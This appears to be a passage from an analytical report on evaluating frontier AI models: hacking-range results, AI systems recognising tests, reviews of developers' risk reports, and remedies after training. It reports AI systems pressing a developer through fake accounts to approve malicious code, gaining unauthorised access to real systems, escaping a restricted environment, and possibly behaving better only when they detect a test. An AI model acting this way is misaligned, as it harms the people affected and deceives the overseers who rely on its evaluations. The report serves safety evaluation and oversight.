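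Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 16 of the 32 steps on average, and Mythos Preview completed 22, a moderate improvement. But Mythos Preview could also do something that no earlier model had done, which is what matters to the owner of a network.

### The hardened network

The Last Ones was an easy target in some respects. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and built harder networks to find out. The hardest is Zero Energy. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

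| | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| AISI published the first success | April 2026 | December 2026 |
| Network | Small and weakly defended | Hardened, with no deliberately planted way in |
| Failed every time | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Succeeded | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 |
| Active defenders | None | None |

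GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The small number of runs matters less, because twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, which would still be very high.

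The lack of defenders is a bigger limitation. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the outside company Irregular, found that the model was hardly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection (52% success versus 51%). Nobody was monitoring Zero Energy, so a model that was barely stealthier than its predecessor could still go from failing every time to succeeding every time. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI calls its network hardened too, but the two organisations built different targets and may define the word differently. AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. That is reasonable for attacks on unmonitored networks, but the evidence is weaker for monitored ones.

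### What the jump means for early review

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy gave almost no basis for predicting the next model's results, because a forecaster cannot extrapolate from scores of zero. Shorter tests would have given some warning. On Irregular's individual challenges, the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting flaws. As with the multi-step exploits discussed earlier, moderate gains on each step can produce a very large gain on the whole attack. But a reviewer could not have calculated from the short tests alone when the whole attack would start to work.

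AISI's expectations were also wrong. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The network had taken five months to build, and the models beat it the first time AISI tested them on it. A stronger model can't improve on a perfect success rate, so Zero Energy can now separate models only by time and cost. Testers who want to measure the next generation of models have to start building a harder network well before those models exist.

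A large jump in ability also makes earlier models a weaker guide to the new one. Anthropic normally argues that if its previous models had no dangerous hidden goals, a new one built by a similar process probably has none either. It gave this argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases. Developers therefore most need to test the finished model when progress is fastest, which is also when they have the least time to do it.

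OpenAI had some warning, since its preliminary tests of GPT-6 Astra had not ruled out the Critical level. That was enough to justify stronger safeguards in advance, but a reviewer could not have learned from those tests that the model would succeed on a hardened network in every completed run.

### Gains after the assessment

AISI limited each attempt on its April network to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit. An attacker with a larger budget could expect better results. An attacker can also try again. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.3 and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

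1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

If nobody is monitoring a network, 3 successes in 10 attempts are almost as worrying as 10 in 10. This would change if defenders noticed the first failed attempt, but the test included no defenders.

People also find better ways to use a model after its release. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same gains as these improvements. Most of the techniques they surveyed, which included better prompts and the use of tools, were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning for these gains usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training. On the invented curve used earlier to illustrate forecasting, a fivefold increase raises a score from 21% to 41%, and a twentyfold increase raises it to 58%.

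Developers have since built many of those techniques into their models, so the 2023 figures may not apply to new ones. But the harness still made a large difference in the 2025 software tests and the 2026 exploit tests described earlier.

A developer may also keep training a model after outsiders have assessed it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports AISI's test of a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The rise from 3 successes to 6 on the 32-step hack could easily be luck, because two equally good versions would produce a rise at least that large nearly one time in five. But the model had probably improved, because the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that the April version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10 attempts.

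Developers can allow for this by setting the alarm below the threshold, as they would for a checkpoint, and by repeating the assessment when tools or training change. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, because it has to cover techniques that don't exist yet.

### Models that recognise a test

More computation and better tools mostly affect estimates of ability. Tests of tendencies have another weakness, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently in ordinary use. Anthropic's System Card, cited in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026), reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with great autonomy, where an accurate result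 matters most.

A model that detects a test may behave just as well outside it. To check whether detecting the test affects the model's behaviour, a developer can suppress its internal representation of being in a test and see whether the behaviour changes, much as Anthropic did with representations of a grader.

A dispute about newer Claude models shows how hard these results are to interpret. During AISI's tests in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested. They disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were more aware of the test. Improved training would make the newer models safer in use,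 but if they only recognised the test, they may be no safer than Mythos 5.

A model may also make the opposite error and attack a real system because it mistakes the system for part of an exercise. To learn how a model behaves in ordinary work, testers need to give it tasks that look like ordinary work.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assembles this kind of evidence for Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. It listed limitations, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

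METR assigned Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes to examine this conclusion. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they worked only from the internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of the models' abilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

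A developer who argues that a model is safe because its abilities are limited has to make the argument again for every stronger model, and the argument fails once a model is capable enough to do catastrophic damage. The developer can then rely only on safeguards and alignment training, which Jurkovic and colleagues found less convincing.

METR had much more access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and it could not settle whether they had, even with the finished models and extensive internal data.

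Better access alone will not solve this problem. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to game the tests. Experience with a model in public use can help, as when METR (2026), in its earlier review of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. A developer that does not release a dangerous model publicly has no such record for it.

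### Use inside the company

Staff often start using a model before anyone has finished assessing it. Anthropic's employees had wide access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public announcement, and used it heavily for programming and generating data. The 24-hour review mentioned earlier came just before this access began. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, Anthropic acknowledges that the most concerning behaviour appeared only in monitored use after that review.

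A 24-hour review is too short for the most relevant tests. At least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy would still have been going when it ended. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If a model does something reckless once in 10,000 tasks, a review of 2,000 tasks will miss it about 82% of the time. At that rate, a million tasks of internal use would produce about a hundred cases.

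Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that developers should stop treating tests before deployment as the main way to keep AI under control, and rely more on gradual deployment and live monitoring. The arithmetic supports this conclusion for rare behaviour. But monitoring detects an action only after the model has taken it, which is too late if the action can't be undone, so a longer review before use is still worthwhile.

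In November 2026 Amodei announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The restriction makes sense because a flawed model that helps build its successor could affect the successor before anyone notices the flaw. Two weeks is enough time for several rounds of multi-day tests, though Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. For his proposed law, Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

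Other safeguards also apply to internal use. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and that the company monitors everything its agents do, including their written reasoning. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from agents they were using internally. Such assessments are necessary because the strongest model may never reach the public. On 15 July, Anthropic's most capable model overall was Model 2, which only its own staff could use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi also notes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

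If a model's capabilities become known only after training, its weights could be stolen before the developer knows how dangerous they are. AISI's results with the safeguards off are a fair guide to what a thief could do with the weights, because a thief can train refusals away, though they do not describe public use. Late testing also puts the developer under financial pressure. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it about a week later. If the tests had revealed a danger that OpenAI had not prepared for, the company would have had to postpone a launch that was days away.

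### Tests that reached real systems

Elicitation can itself cause harm because it gives a capable model hacking tools and removes its safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the test in which Mythos 5 pressed the developer. AISI had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and had deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

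*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The test instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. In August, staff collecting transcripts for METR found some that the search had missed. A scan of these revealed the fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

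A design reviewer would have approved the test, since the plan called for isolation. The remedy, which needs no AI, is for someone to try to reach the internet from the machine the model will use before each test.

### The remedies left after training

If an assessment reveals a dangerous ability, the developer can restrict the model, hold it back, retrain it or try to remove the knowledge behind the ability.

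Restrictions have improved quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The 8.5% that still get through are too many for refusals to work alone. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore monitors accounts across conversations and makes the model refuse more when an account looks risky. This gives persistent attackers fewer useful attempts, but neither refusals nor monitoring stops someone who has stolen the weights.

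Holding a model back protects the public more reliably. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and has since paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. But staff can still misuse a withheld model, thieves can steal it, and other developers catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later matched Mythos Preview's original result of 3 successes in 10 attempts on The Last Ones. The developer can use the delay to repair vulnerable software and improve its filters. Deleting the weights would remove the risk of theft, but the developer would lose everything it spent on them.

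Retraining works better on tendencies than on abilities. Nearly all the severe incidents that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, including one that escaped from a restricted environment and posted about its exploit on public websites. Anthropic describes the final version as "greatly improved" but says that reckless and deceptive behaviour has not completely disappeared. Repeating post-training costs much less than repeating pretraining, but the result is difficult to check. A developer that trains against the failures in a test cannot rely on that test again, because the model may have learned only to pass it. Testers need scenarios that were not used in the retraining.

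Removing knowledge from a finished model is the least reliable remedy. Further training on ordinary text undid the circuit-breaking method that O'Brien and colleagues tested. In 2024 Deeb and Roger took models from which a set of facts had supposedly been removed and retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their earlier accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining, so most of the information had still been in the weights. Removal can still help a company that keeps its weights private, since ordinary customers can't retrain the model. For an ability such as writing exploits, it helps as little as data filtering does, because the skill is hard to separate from ordinary programming.
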